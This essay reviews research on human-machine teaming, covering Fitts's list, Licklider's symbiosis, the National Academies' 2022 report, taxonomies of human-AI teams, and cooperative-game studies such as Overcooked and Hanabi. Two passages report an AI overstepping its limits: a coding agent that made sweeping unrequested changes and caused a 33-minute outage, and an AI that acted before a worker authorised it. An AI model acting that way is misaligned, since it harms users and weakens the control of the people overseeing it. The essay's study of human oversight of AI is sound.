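# Human-machine teaming with AI: what it requires and why AI is still applied narrowly

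## What human-machine teaming is and where the idea came from

In human-machine teaming, people and AI systems work toward a common goal, and what each does next depends on what the other has just done. The machine has some freedom to act, but people keep control. Some writers call it "human-AI teaming" or "human-autonomy teaming". Psychologists and engineers began asking how people and machines should share work in the early 1950s, long before machines could hold a conversation. The US Air Force later sponsored a research agenda on the subject, and programmers now work with AI this way every day.

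Suppose the checkout page of an online shop starts failing at two in the morning. An alarm wakes the engineer on duty, who opens a terminal and tells a coding agent to find the cause. The agent reads the error logs, compares them with recent releases and reports that the failures began four minutes after a new version of the payment service went live. It proposes going back to the old version. The engineer remembers that the new version also changed the customer database, which the old one might no longer read correctly, and tells the agent to switch off the new payment feature instead. The agent shows the engineer the command and runs it after the engineer approves, and the errors stop. The agent then drafts a report on the outage, and the engineer corrects its account of the cause.

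The shop is invented, but the stages follow a walkthrough in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026). SREs, or site reliability engineers, keep Google's services running, and Gemini CLI lets them use Google's Gemini model from the command line. Carlesso notes in the abstract that Google's incident is also simulated, so it illustrates a way of working but doesn't show how often it succeeds.

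The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, includes a case that went less well. In *Incident 1673*, a developer reported asking a Gemini coding agent to fix a login system. By that developer's account, the agent made sweeping changes beyond the fix, altered the settings that direct visitors to the site and took the service down for 33 minutes. The tools in the two cases are much alike, and a large part of the difference is who could stop which actions, and when.

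### Agents, autonomy and the loop

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used roughly this definition in a February 2026 study of agents. An older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig is much wider. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, it covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would include a thermostat. The narrower definition is the useful one here because it excludes a chatbot that only recommends switching off the payment feature and leaves every action to the engineer.

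Automation and autonomy are harder to distinguish. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, defines automation as technology that performs a task without continuous input from an operator. A script that restarts a server whenever its memory fills up is automation. The report defines autonomy as the capacity to respond to situations that the designers did not program for or anticipate. The agent in the outage has some autonomy, because nobody wrote a rule for that particular release and error. The report also cites an earlier definition of automation as a machine's performance of a function that a person used to perform. By that definition, what counts as automation changes over time. Autonomy comes in degrees, since a system may handle part of a task by itself and need a person for the rest.

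Three phrases describe the person's role while the system acts. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as the engineer did. With a human on the loop, the agent goes ahead while a person watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, the agent repairs the checkout page alone and the engineer learns of it afterward. The same software can run in all three ways. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study, new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it act without case-by-case approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Users who do this are no longer in the loop, and they are on the loop only if they watch the agent work.

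Usage varies in the military literature. The National Academies reserve "on-the-loop control" for systems so fast, or handling so much, that nobody expects a person to step in before an error happens. The person can switch the system off or change its behaviour only afterwards, which is much weaker than a veto. In human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, "out of the loop" usually refers to a performance problem in which people who oversee automation are slower to notice that something has gone wrong and to understand it. Someone assigned to supervise a system can therefore still be out of the loop in this sense.

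### Fitts's list

The first influential attempt to decide how to divide work between people and machines came from air traffic control. In 1951 ten psychologists, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as their editor, advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the role of people in a future control system. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), set out four possibilities: full automation, automation with human monitors, semi-automatic machinery with people performing the critical functions, and human controllers with better displays and computers. To help choose among them, the psychologists listed what people did better and what the machines of the day did better.

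| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
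| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Judgment | |

Some of the entries rested on measurements. A person can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, while disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin righting an aircraft by its instruments. Other entries were closer to informed opinion, as the psychologists admitted. They also warned that nobody could foresee what machines would one day be able to do. They were right to do so, because the agent in the outage above finds a pattern in the logs and reasons from scattered evidence to a probable cause, and both abilities belong in the left-hand column.

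The same chapter's advice on monitoring has lasted better than the list. Fitts and colleagues wrote that people on long, uneventful watches grow bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and that nobody can take over sensibly in an emergency without knowing what the traffic looked like just before it. They concluded that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. For instance, equipment might prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. The chairman of the sponsoring committee noted in his foreword that readers might dispute this conclusion, and called for experiments. An engineer who watches a coding agent at work is doing the kind of monitoring that Fitts's group advised against.

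### Licklider's symbiosis

Nine years later the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer relationship than a division of labour. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms living in close association, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. In 1957 Licklider had recorded how he spent his working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting figures. He once spent several hours putting six experiments on speech into comparable form, then saw the answer in a few seconds. He knew that a sample of one proved little, but it suggested to him that a machine could take over most of what filled a scientist's day, provided it could follow along as the work changed direction.

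In 1960, Licklider wanted to think with a computer as one does with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". It would help to work out what question to ask, and do so quickly enough to keep up with events. Computers at the time could not do this. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle with one. The commander formulates the problem today and sits down with a programmer tomorrow. Next week the computer spends five minutes assembling the program and 47 seconds calculating, then prints 20 feet of paper covered in numbers, long after the battle has ended.

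In Licklider's proposal, the computer was to be a junior colleague. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle very rare situations, while the computer would test, calculate, simulate and plot. He gave the computer a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of such proposals, reads Licklider as describing a co-equal partnership, but the original text does not support that reading.

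Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually do most of the thinking, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that they would not do much thinking of military significance by themselves before 1980. Until machines took over most of the thinking, people and computers would work closely together, for a period that might last 10 years or 500. On this view, teaming is worthwhile as long as each side can do something the other cannot, which leaves open what happens to it as machines improve.

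### From dividing tasks to designing joint work

Fitts's list can be used to assign each task to whichever party, human or machine, does it better. By the 1980s, researchers had seen enough automated plants and cockpits to doubt this approach. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator rather than remove them, because the operator is still responsible for abnormal conditions, which are the hard part of the job.

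Two years later Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied the argument to AI. The expert systems of the time were programs that gathered facts from a user and returned a diagnosis or a plan. Woods pointed out that such a program uses the person as its interface to the world, to type in the data and filter out bad answers. The person remains responsible for the outcome but can in practice only accept or reject the program's answer. People will stop overriding the machine if the penalty for doing so wrongly is heavy, and they will reject everything if they distrust it. Woods quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that was built to do the whole job itself but left five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job had no idea why the software had placed the rest as it did, and had to rethink the problem from the start.

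His remedy was to treat the person and the machine as one system and to judge it by whether the two together outperform either alone. This demanding standard also changes how one sees the approval step in the outage, because a request for approval protects the shop only if the engineer can tell a good command from a bad one. This engineer could, because he or she happened to remember something about the database.

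Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, went further and rejected lists that divide tasks between people and machines altogether. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automation changes the work that remains and that people adapt their skills and routines to it, so a designer cannot replace a person with a machine and leave everything else as it was. They proposed asking instead how to make people and automation "get along together".

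De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the main regularity of automation, which is that people automate what machines do better, and that theories of partnership never specify whether a designer should automate a given function. They also show that the 1951 report anticipated much of the later criticism, including the concern that pilots who rely on the autopilot lose the skill of flying by hand. Fitts himself, however, called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

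De Winter and Dodou's defence is reasonable for designers, who have to decide what to build. But it concerns which jobs go to the machine, and does little to help the person left with the rest. When an agent can attempt nearly every step of a repair, most of the difficulty is in the work left to that person.

### What the Air Force and the software makers want

In 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies how good the research on people working with AI was, and what was missing. A committee of 11 specialists had nine months for the work. It reviewed the literature, held a two-day online workshop and published its report in 2022. The background to the request was a military plan to coordinate operations across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. Such coordination produces far more data than staff officers can read.

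The committee reasoned that AI systems cannot operate alone in complex and novel conditions because they fail in situations unlike their training data, carry hidden biases and lack a grasp of cause and effect. People must therefore manage them, but thirty years of research had shown that people are poor at monitoring complex automation. Since neither could be relied on to compensate for the other, designers would have to treat the two as a team and work on how they interact. The National Academies warned that such a team would outperform its members only if people could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make good decisions based on its output and exert control in time. The report closed with 57 research objectives to be pursued over up to 15 years.

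The first step of that argument is weaker now. The committee expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations "for the foreseeable future", but by February 2026 Anthropic was describing systems of several agents that worked autonomously for hours. The rest of the argument holds up better, because people have not become better monitors since 2022. Besides its practical reasons for giving people authority over the AI, the committee also had ethical ones, which do not depend on the AI being weak.

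The armed forces mostly hope for speed. The National Academies list faster processing of surveillance data, automated mission planning, quicker target selection, longer operations, and the ability to act in contested areas where a human controller may have few opportunities to intervene. The last of these is hard to reconcile with the committee's own demand for timely human control.

Software companies also want speed. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google's engineers use Gemini CLI to reduce mean time to mitigation, the average time it takes to stop an outage from hurting users, while staying in control of safety and validation. They also want to eliminate toil, the repetitive manual work that Licklider found in his own diary. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* describes a system that reviews past incidents and labels their risks so that agents can consult the labels before they act. Google's *AI in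 SRE*, a longer paper, also describes repairs that agents make autonomously within set limits. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, advertises an "agentic teammate"; Sheppard's *AI SRE* puts the average cost of outages at $300 million a year per company and promises to keep humans in control. These are marketing claims, so they are evidence only of what vendors think customers want to hear.

Customers are buying coding agents. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that show signs of coding agent use has more than doubled since late 2025.

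The military and the software industry want much the same thing and make much the same promise about it. Waiting for a person to approve an action gives up some of the speed that made the machine attractive. Without that wait, someone has to notice any error soon enough to matter. A commander cannot undo a strike, whereas an engineer can often undo a bad software change within the hour.

The first question is what teaming requires for people to keep control in practice, not just formally. The second is how far the present use of AI falls short of that, given that military AI was described as narrow in 2023 and the models have since become general.

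## When an AI system is a teammate and when it is a tool

During the outage at the online shop, the engineer and the coding agent took turns, and each changed what the other did next. Whether they were a team depends on the definition. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, requires only collaborative work between people and AI toward shared goals, a definition that would cover nearly any use of AI in an office.

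The National Academies draw a stricter standard from research on human teams: a team has common goals, assigned roles and interdependence, meaning the degree to which what one member does depends on, and affects, what another does. A soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet and a map, but these are equipment and not team members because they don't adjust to what the soldier does. The National Academies also exclude groups whose members report separately to the same officer and receive separate orders.

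### The fullest definition, piece by piece

*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest definition in current use. Berretta and colleagues mapped which papers from 2021 onward cited which others, read the best-connected ones, and found that most used words such as "partner" and "teammate" without explaining them. The one elaborate definition they found, by O'Neill and colleagues, focused on what the machine must have, such as a high degree of agency and a way to convey its intent. Berretta and colleagues instead defined the teaming itself, drawing on research on human teams.

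By one definition, people and at least partly autonomous AI systems form a team when they contribute unique and complementary capabilities and work interdependently toward a common goal. Their roles change as the work goes on, so they have to coordinate and communicate. To do so, they need to know each other's intentions, share an awareness of the situation and an understanding of the task, and trust one another.

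| Element | In the outage | What an observer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | The agent's findings shape the engineer's order, which changes the agent's plan | Who acted after whom, and whether a different output from one would have changed what the other did |
| Complementary abilities | The agent compares logs with releases; the engineer remembers the database change | How well each does alone |
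| Common goal | Both work to stop the errors | The person's stated aim and the machine's instructions |
| Changing roles | The agent investigates, then carries out an order, then drafts a report | The record of who did what |
| Communication | The agent shows a command and the engineer approves it | The messages |
| Shared understanding | The engineer knows what the command will do | Only indirectly, by testing whether each can predict the other |
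| Trust | The engineer believes the agent's account of the cause | How often the engineer accepts the agent's output; the feeling itself only by asking |

An outsider can inspect evidence of interdependence, abilities, roles and communication, but shared goals are harder to verify. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) ask what it means to share a goal with an AI system, and whether the goal must be shared for the single task or for the team as a whole. This distinction mattered during the outage because both parties wanted the errors to stop, but the engineer also wanted to keep the customer database readable, and the agent's first proposal might have achieved one of these goals while undermining the other.

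Trust depends on how people perceive the machine, and Berretta and colleagues classify it as a matter of perception. They also list perceived interdependence separately from actual interdependence, since a person may feel closely tied to a system that would behave the same with any user. The National Academies cite a related measure, "teammate-likeness", which is the extent to which an operator perceives a machine as benevolent, emotive and communicative rather than as an instrument. A friendlier voice might raise that score without changing how the work gets done.

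The phrase "acting as team members" is the weakest part of the definition because it is meant to separate a teammate from a tool but is circular. Hughes and Habli looked for the "team" component in such definitions and could clearly locate it only in the perception that the AI is a teammate.

The definition also mixes what makes a team with what makes a good one. Two pilots who distrust each other are still a crew, though a dangerous one. A surgeon and an anaesthetist are a team even though they keep the same roles all day. Many experiments ignore changing roles anyway. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of empirical studies, found that many of them fail to address adaptability. Shared understanding matters a great deal to how well people and machines work together, but it makes more sense to treat it as a requirement for good teamwork than as a condition for being a team.

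An AI system is a teammate if it and a person work toward the same goal, each one's actions depend on the other's, and the system has some freedom in how it does its part. The National Academies similarly require that an AI system be capable of interdependence and have a degree of autonomy.

### Four kinds of interdependence

That test depends mostly on interdependence. Hughes and Habli, of the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, take four forms of it from a taxonomy of human teams.

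With pooled interdependence, each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. A person might translate the first half of a manual while an AI system translates the second. With sequential interdependence, one member has to act before another can, as when an AI system suggests a label for a photograph and a person then accepts or rejects it. With reciprocal interdependence, two members go back and forth, as in the outage. With intensive interdependence, all the members interact as a unit, as a surgical team does during an operation.

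It is unclear whether pooled work counts as teaming. The taxonomy includes it among the ways a team can operate, but the National Academies exclude almost exactly this arrangement with their example of people reporting separately to one officer. Hughes and Habli found no pooled work in the experiments they reviewed, so the disagreement has had little effect on research so far. It may matter more in offices, where a manager can easily give half of a job to an employee and half to an AI agent without the two ever communicating.

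The distinction between reciprocal and intensive work also has a flaw. Reciprocal work is one-on-one by definition, so the work of an engineer and a single agent can never count as intensive, however closely they cooperate. Adding a second agent could change the category. The four kinds therefore reflect the size of the group as well as how tightly its members depend on each other.

### Five types of team in the experiments

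Hughes and Habli examined what researchers have studied under the name "human-AI team". They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase or a variant of it, and got 552 records. After they removed duplicates, books, papers on other subjects and a few they could not use, 252 remained. Of these, 111 used the phrase only for the performance of a system that included people and AI, and did not describe the setup further. Another 22 were about building AI systems. Only 57 of the rest reported experiments, and four of those experiments involved no AI, which left 53 papers with 54 studies.

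Hughes then labelled each study by its kind of interdependence, whether the members could swap roles, who led, and how information travelled between them. Studies with identical labels formed a type. Hughes and Habli left physical distance and the team's life span out of the grouping because both were hard to apply to software in a laboratory. Hughes did the labelling alone, and another reader might have placed some studies differently.

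| Type | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI makes a recommendation, then one person decides | Identifying dog breeds and everyday objects in pictures |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different roles share the lead | An AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a reconnaissance flight |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One person and one AI with different roles go back and forth, and one of them leads | Delivering orders in the cooking game *Overcooked* |
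| Paired equanimity | 4 | One person and one AI do the same job and share the lead | Scoring goals in the car-football game *Rocket League* |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Agreeing on answers to a quiz |

The remaining 12 studies fit none of these types. Across all the studies, the most common experiment had one person and one AI system play a game together and try to win. People managed others in 20 studies, while the AI managed others in two and gave advice in 32.

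An AI assistant and a *Rocket League* partner each form a team of two with a person, but the two teams differ on all four characteristics that Hughes used to group teams. An experiment on how two players share the lead during a match is therefore weak evidence about a person who alone decides whether to accept a label. Hughes and Habli warn that reviews that pool such studies lose these differences, and that readers may not be able to tell which advice applies to their own team. This is a reasonable inference from how the teams were set up, but Hughes and Habli did not compare outcomes across the types of team, and some findings may transfer anyway.

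Work on the outage most resembles the cooking game, because the engineer and the agent go back and forth and the engineer leads. Only six of the 54 studies examined teams of that type, so there is little experimental research on the arrangement that programmers now use every day.

Hughes and Habli also applied the full definition strictly. It would remove all 18 studies of AI assistants, because the assistants are hard to distinguish from simple tools, and the seven equanimity studies, because members who do the same job have no unique capabilities. Together these are 25 studies, or 46 percent of the field's experiments. Excluding the assistants seems right, but the definition is probably wrong to require unique capabilities, since two rowers in a boat do the same job and are plainly a team.

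### Five hard cases

In one of the studies, a face-recognition system at the gate of a restricted building compares each visitor with the records and recommends whether to open, and a guard decides. The researchers called this a human-AI team. By the shorter test, the system is a tool, because the guard's decision depends on the recommendation but nothing the guard does affects what the system does next. It would be a teammate if it let most people in by itself, called the guard about doubtful faces and used the guard's answers to adjust what it did later.

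A thermostat acts by itself and met the old textbook definition of an agent, but it is not a teammate because it shares no common goal with its user. If someone opens a window in January to air the room, the thermostat detects the cold and turns up the heating, working against the person whose comfort it is supposed to serve. Hughes and Habli note that one can, with some generosity, find team qualities in a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator, but they doubt that doing so helps anyone.

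Search dogs are the best evidence that a teammate need not be human. The National Academies describe how soldiers and police worked with trained dogs and drones after an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. A handler directs the dog to part of the rubble, the dog follows a scent on its own, and people change where they dig based on its signal. The dog cannot discuss the plan and does not search the way a person would. The drones are less clearly teammates, because people had to process their data by hand after each flight.

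A chatbot that answers one question is a tool. Hughes and Habli observe that researchers usually expect a team to form on purpose and last for more than one interaction. But the same chatbot may later become a teammate if the person asks it to work on a budget, corrects its assumptions and lets it revise the figures. Because the distinction depends on the working arrangement, it makes little sense to classify a product permanently as one or the other.

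An agent that has worked on one project for weeks easily meets the test, since it and the people on the project have responded to each other's work and decisions many times. Shared understanding is also hardest to keep with such an agent. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that it revises its plans as it goes and produces fluent explanations whose basis is hard to establish. It may also change between sessions, because the developer updates the model, someone gives it new tools or its stored memory shifts what it attends to. An engineer who learned the agent's habits in the first week may be working with a rather different system in the third without having been told. Human colleagues change their minds too, but shared norms and accountability constrain them. Lou and colleagues present a theoretical argument and a research agenda, and they have not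 measured how often this happens.

### The objection to the word "teammate"

Some researchers think no machine should be called a teammate. Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models, so people may distrust them and reject them from their teams. A machine also has no stake in the outcome. If a shop loses a night's sales, the engineer has to explain why, but the AI agent does not.

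Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, has made the case at greatest length. In his essay *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he argues that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what it will do because they, not the machines, are responsible for the outcome. He prefers the terms "supertools" and "active appliances". His model for such tools is the digital camera, which contains a lot of AI but lets users take the picture they want.

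Shneiderman thinks that the teammate metaphor also misleads designers. A designer who imagines a human helper may build a robot that clears the table and carries the plates to the dishwasher. Shneiderman would rather put a small dishwasher beside the table, so that an older person can slide the plates in without help.

A passage from his book, published as *Hitting the Books*, also warns that talk of a perfect teammate will mislead and disappoint users. Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* quotes a similar warning from Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who says that people who treat humanlike robots as peers may grow attached to them, misjudge what they are for and expect them to take responsibility. Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024) provide some supporting evidence in their review, *AI-teaming*. They report that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination,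 communication and trust, and that trust tends to decline over time because people overestimate the system at first. This doesn't show that the word "teammate" causes the overestimate, since advertising or a fluent writing style could also cause it.

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, makes a different objection, that calling AI a collaborator takes credit away from the people whose work it relies on. To collaborate is to labour together, and much of the labour an AI contributes comes from people who label training data, many of them in poorer countries. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers earned less than two dollars an hour for labelling disturbing material to build ChatGPT's toxicity filters. Health workers, farmers and wildlife patrollers have also labelled examples for systems meant to automate part of their own work.

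Sarkar wants to call AI a tool or an instrument rather than a teammate. But by his own account, people usually credit only a tool's maker and its user, and the data labellers are neither. Changing the word would stop credit from going to the machine, but it wouldn't necessarily give that credit to the labellers, who would benefit more from pay and acknowledgement.

### The reply, and what depends on it

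The National Academies considered Shneiderman's argument and kept the word "teammate". They argued that armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, so team members need not all be human. The important things about a member are what it does, needs to know and contributes. They also rejected the assumption that calling a person and an AI system a team makes them equal in ability, responsibility or authority. On this view, a search dog that its handler depends on can be a teammate without having legal liability, because "teammate" describes a role in coordination and implies nothing about moral status.

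This definition answers the points about stake and responsibility, because a role in coordination requires neither. It is less helpful for users who have never read it, because outside research "teammate" usually suggests loyalty and a share of the blame. A company that sells an "agentic teammate" presumably likes those associations. The committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of what an effective teammate needs, and defended the word partly because it gives designers a target.

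The choice between "tool" and "teammate" influences what engineers build, though Bruni et al., who build such systems professionally, have a point when they call the whole debate "quite sterile". They propose "sidekick" as a different metaphor. Someone designing a tool for the outage would probably concentrate on a clear display of the logs and a button that reverses the last release. Someone designing a teammate has to consider when the agent should interrupt, how it should explain its plan and what it should do when the engineer disagrees. The engineer needs both sets of features, and an agent that can change a live payment system is unsafe without the teammate features.

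Calling an AI system a teammate or a tool can do the most harm when people assign blame. Suppose a guard at a gate lets in the wrong person on the system's advice. Calling the system a tool seems to put all the blame on the guard, who may have had only a few seconds to decide and no reason to doubt the advice. Calling it a teammate seems to shift part of the blame to a machine that cannot pay damages or lose its job. Neither label indicates what the guard could have known, who set the system's error rate or who decided how many visitors one guard should handle. Those facts should determine how the guard, the employer and the manufacturer share responsibility.

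Hughes and Habli see the same difficulty in regulation. A regulator may oversee a clinician's qualifications and a medical device separately but have no way to oversee the clinician and device working together. Similarly, safety engineers cannot assess a team until someone has specified who and what belongs to it.

### What workers want from an AI coworker

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (September 2026) studied people who work with AI every day. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees and listed 75 qualities that make a coworker great. They then surveyed 1,534 others, of whom 732 rated how important each quality was in a human coworker and 802 rated the same qualities in an AI. "AI-native" means that AI use is routine and that people regularly pass its output to one another. Choudhuri and colleagues use "co-worker" for a practical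 role in such work and, much like the National Academies, say that sharing the role does not make people and AI equivalent.

The ratings differed clearly for 37 of the 75 qualities, with respondents wanting 18 more from people and 19 more from AI. Above all, they expected an AI to start with relevant knowledge of the field, whereas a human colleague could learn it on the job. They also cared more about seeing an AI's reasoning and uncertainty than a person's, mostly so that they could check its output and catch errors. They wanted people to take ownership of the result and be willing to answer for it. One interviewee said the worst outcome was having to clean up the mess after an AI made decisions the interviewee should have made.

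For each of 17 qualities, a sizeable minority of respondents thought an AI did not need it or would be worse for having it. Ten of these qualities concerned warmth and recognition, such as empathy, friendliness and sharing credit. Some respondents liked an AI that let them work without feeling judged, while others feared that artificial warmth would become hard to tell from real warmth. Six concerned influence over how people work together, including building consensus and managing conflict. One respondent thought neither side of a dispute should trust an AI to mediate. The remaining quality was ownership of the work.

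The respondents wanted an AI to coordinate with them much as a teammate would, by tracking the work, confirming that it had understood and passing on information at the right time. They were much less willing to give it the status of a teammate. They all worked at one technology company and most used AI several times a day, so nurses or soldiers might answer differently. These are also stated preferences, and about one in ten of those invited replied.

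Interviewees also disagreed about how much initiative an AI should take. Some wanted it to notice what they needed before they asked, and others wanted it to wait until they asked. Even those who welcomed initiative expected the AI to do only what they had authorised. One respondent described an AI that acted too early, on something the respondent never intended to do, and the damage control that followed.

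## What working together demands of a machine

An AI system can count as a teammate and still be a bad one, like the AI that acted too early and left someone else to control the damage. In 2004 the research psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich tried to work out what a good one would need. They first asked what lets people work together, as when drivers share a road or a relay team runs a race. They identified four requirements and derived from them ten challenges for anyone building machines that work with people.

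### Four requirements and ten challenges

People who work together need an agreement to do so, often unspoken, which Klein's group called the Basic Compact. Each party puts some short-term aims aside for the common goal, helps clear up misunderstandings, and gives a signal before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car is less predictable than usual.

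Team members also need to predict one another, because planning a move that depends on a partner requires some idea of what the partner will do. Skilled teams learn to do this through long experience together, while bureaucracies with high turnover rely on written procedures. Even good predictions fail when conditions and priorities change, so a team also needs directability, the capacity of its members to redirect one another. It also needs common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that members share and keep up to date.

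Klein's group saw how much work common ground takes when they observed an Army exercise. Someone entered a critical event on the large display that the whole staff shared. The display did not show who had noticed the change, so the brigade commander called one of his officers to check, which was an aide's job.

Klein's group gave the ten challenges as a plain list, but they fit fairly well under the four requirements.

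| Requirement | What a machine would have to do |
|---|---|
| Agreement to work together | Accept the joint goals and its own role, and signal when it cannot carry on; negotiate goals; treat plans as open to revision; help keep the cost of coordination down |
| Predictability | Behave in ways its partners can foresee; make its status and intentions obvious; keep an adequate model of what its partners intend and whether they are in trouble |
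| Directability | Let people adjust its behaviour as the work goes on |
| Common ground | Interpret its partners' signals; draw attention to what matters without flooding people with messages |

Managing attention is difficult. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can compensate without the crew noticing. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over an aircraft they are not ready to fly. Designers usually add an alarm with a fixed threshold, but it tends to sound too early in some situations and too late in others.

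Two years earlier, *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) named just two basic characteristics: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. The longer list adds what the machine must do in return, such as noticing that its human partner is struggling. In 2004, Klein's group thought no foreseeable machine could fully make the kind of agreement that people make with each other. The best they could imagine was a partner like a young child or a novice, who takes things literally and misses nuance.

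They also noticed that an agent may become harder to predict when it adapts to its partner, and that the more it adjusts to an operator's way of working, the less willing the operator may be to adjust to it.

### Strong players, poor partners

Cooperative games let researchers test some of this with real people. Many of the best game-playing agents learn by self-play, which means playing many games with copies of themselves. Self-play produced superhuman players of Go, but Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that cooperation is different because a partner's mistake hurts both players, while an opponent's mistake can only help an agent that has planned for the best reply. In their example, an agent expects its partner to make the best move and aims for a joint reward of 8, but the partner makes the other move and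 the two get 1, the worst result available.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it for 20 points, as many times as they can. Most of the five kitchens were designed to make the cooks get in each other's way or need each other's help. One agent learned by self-play and another by playing with a population of other agents. A third practised with a crude imitation of a human player that the researchers made from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

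Sixty people recruited online then each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation human scored significantly better overall than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other two agents in the remaining two.

In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agent played as if everyone would move in one direction, and it kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In another kitchen, it used only the top pot and waited there while its partner filled the bottom one. The performance gap between the agents was smaller with real people than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues guessed that people had worked out how to work with an inflexible partner, which would mean that the people did most of the adapting.

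The card game Hanabi makes prediction harder. Players hold their cards facing outward, so each sees the partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to build five coloured piles in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They may communicate about the cards only through a limited number of hints, each of which identifies all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Any further meaning depends on what the partners have learned to read into a hint, and agents trained together tend to invent private codes. In published results, one learned agent averaged 24.0 points with copies of itself and 9.2 with people, though the two scores came from different test conditions.

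*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared two AI partners for human players. SmartBot follows rules that a programmer wrote. Other-Play learned the game by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to prevent private codes and prepare it to play with unfamiliar partners. Each of 29 people played three games with each agent without knowing which was which.

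The scores did not differ significantly, but players preferred SmartBot on seven of eight questions, including which agent they trusted more, understood better and found more reliable. They were split on the eighth question, about mental workload. Some players found Other-Play undemanding only because they had given up on it. One said, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

Experienced players disliked Other-Play most. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it and scored much higher with it overall than with SmartBot, one by 70 points to 35 over three games. All three still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, and that this skill becomes useless with a partner whose moves they cannot interpret. With 29 participants, the study could easily have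 missed a modest difference in score, but the preference was too consistent to attribute to chance.

A larger follow-up with 241 people had similar results. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that the team's final score was a worse predictor of which agents people liked than other measures, including how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents. Someone who chooses an AI partner on test scores alone may therefore end up with one that people would rather not work with.

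### What later agents learned to do

If an agent doesn't adapt to its partner, training it with many partners helps, but only to the extent that those partners behave differently. Some versions of *Overcooked* have tomatoes as well as onions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose practice partners had all cooked onion soup, because tomato soup took more steps. When a person started collecting tomatoes, the agent still added onions, which made the soup worthless.

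Practice partners also tend to have fixed habits, whereas people change theirs in response to the agent. Letting two agents adapt to each other during training doesn't solve this. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained this way succeeded every time with their training partners but 18.75 percent of the time with new ones.

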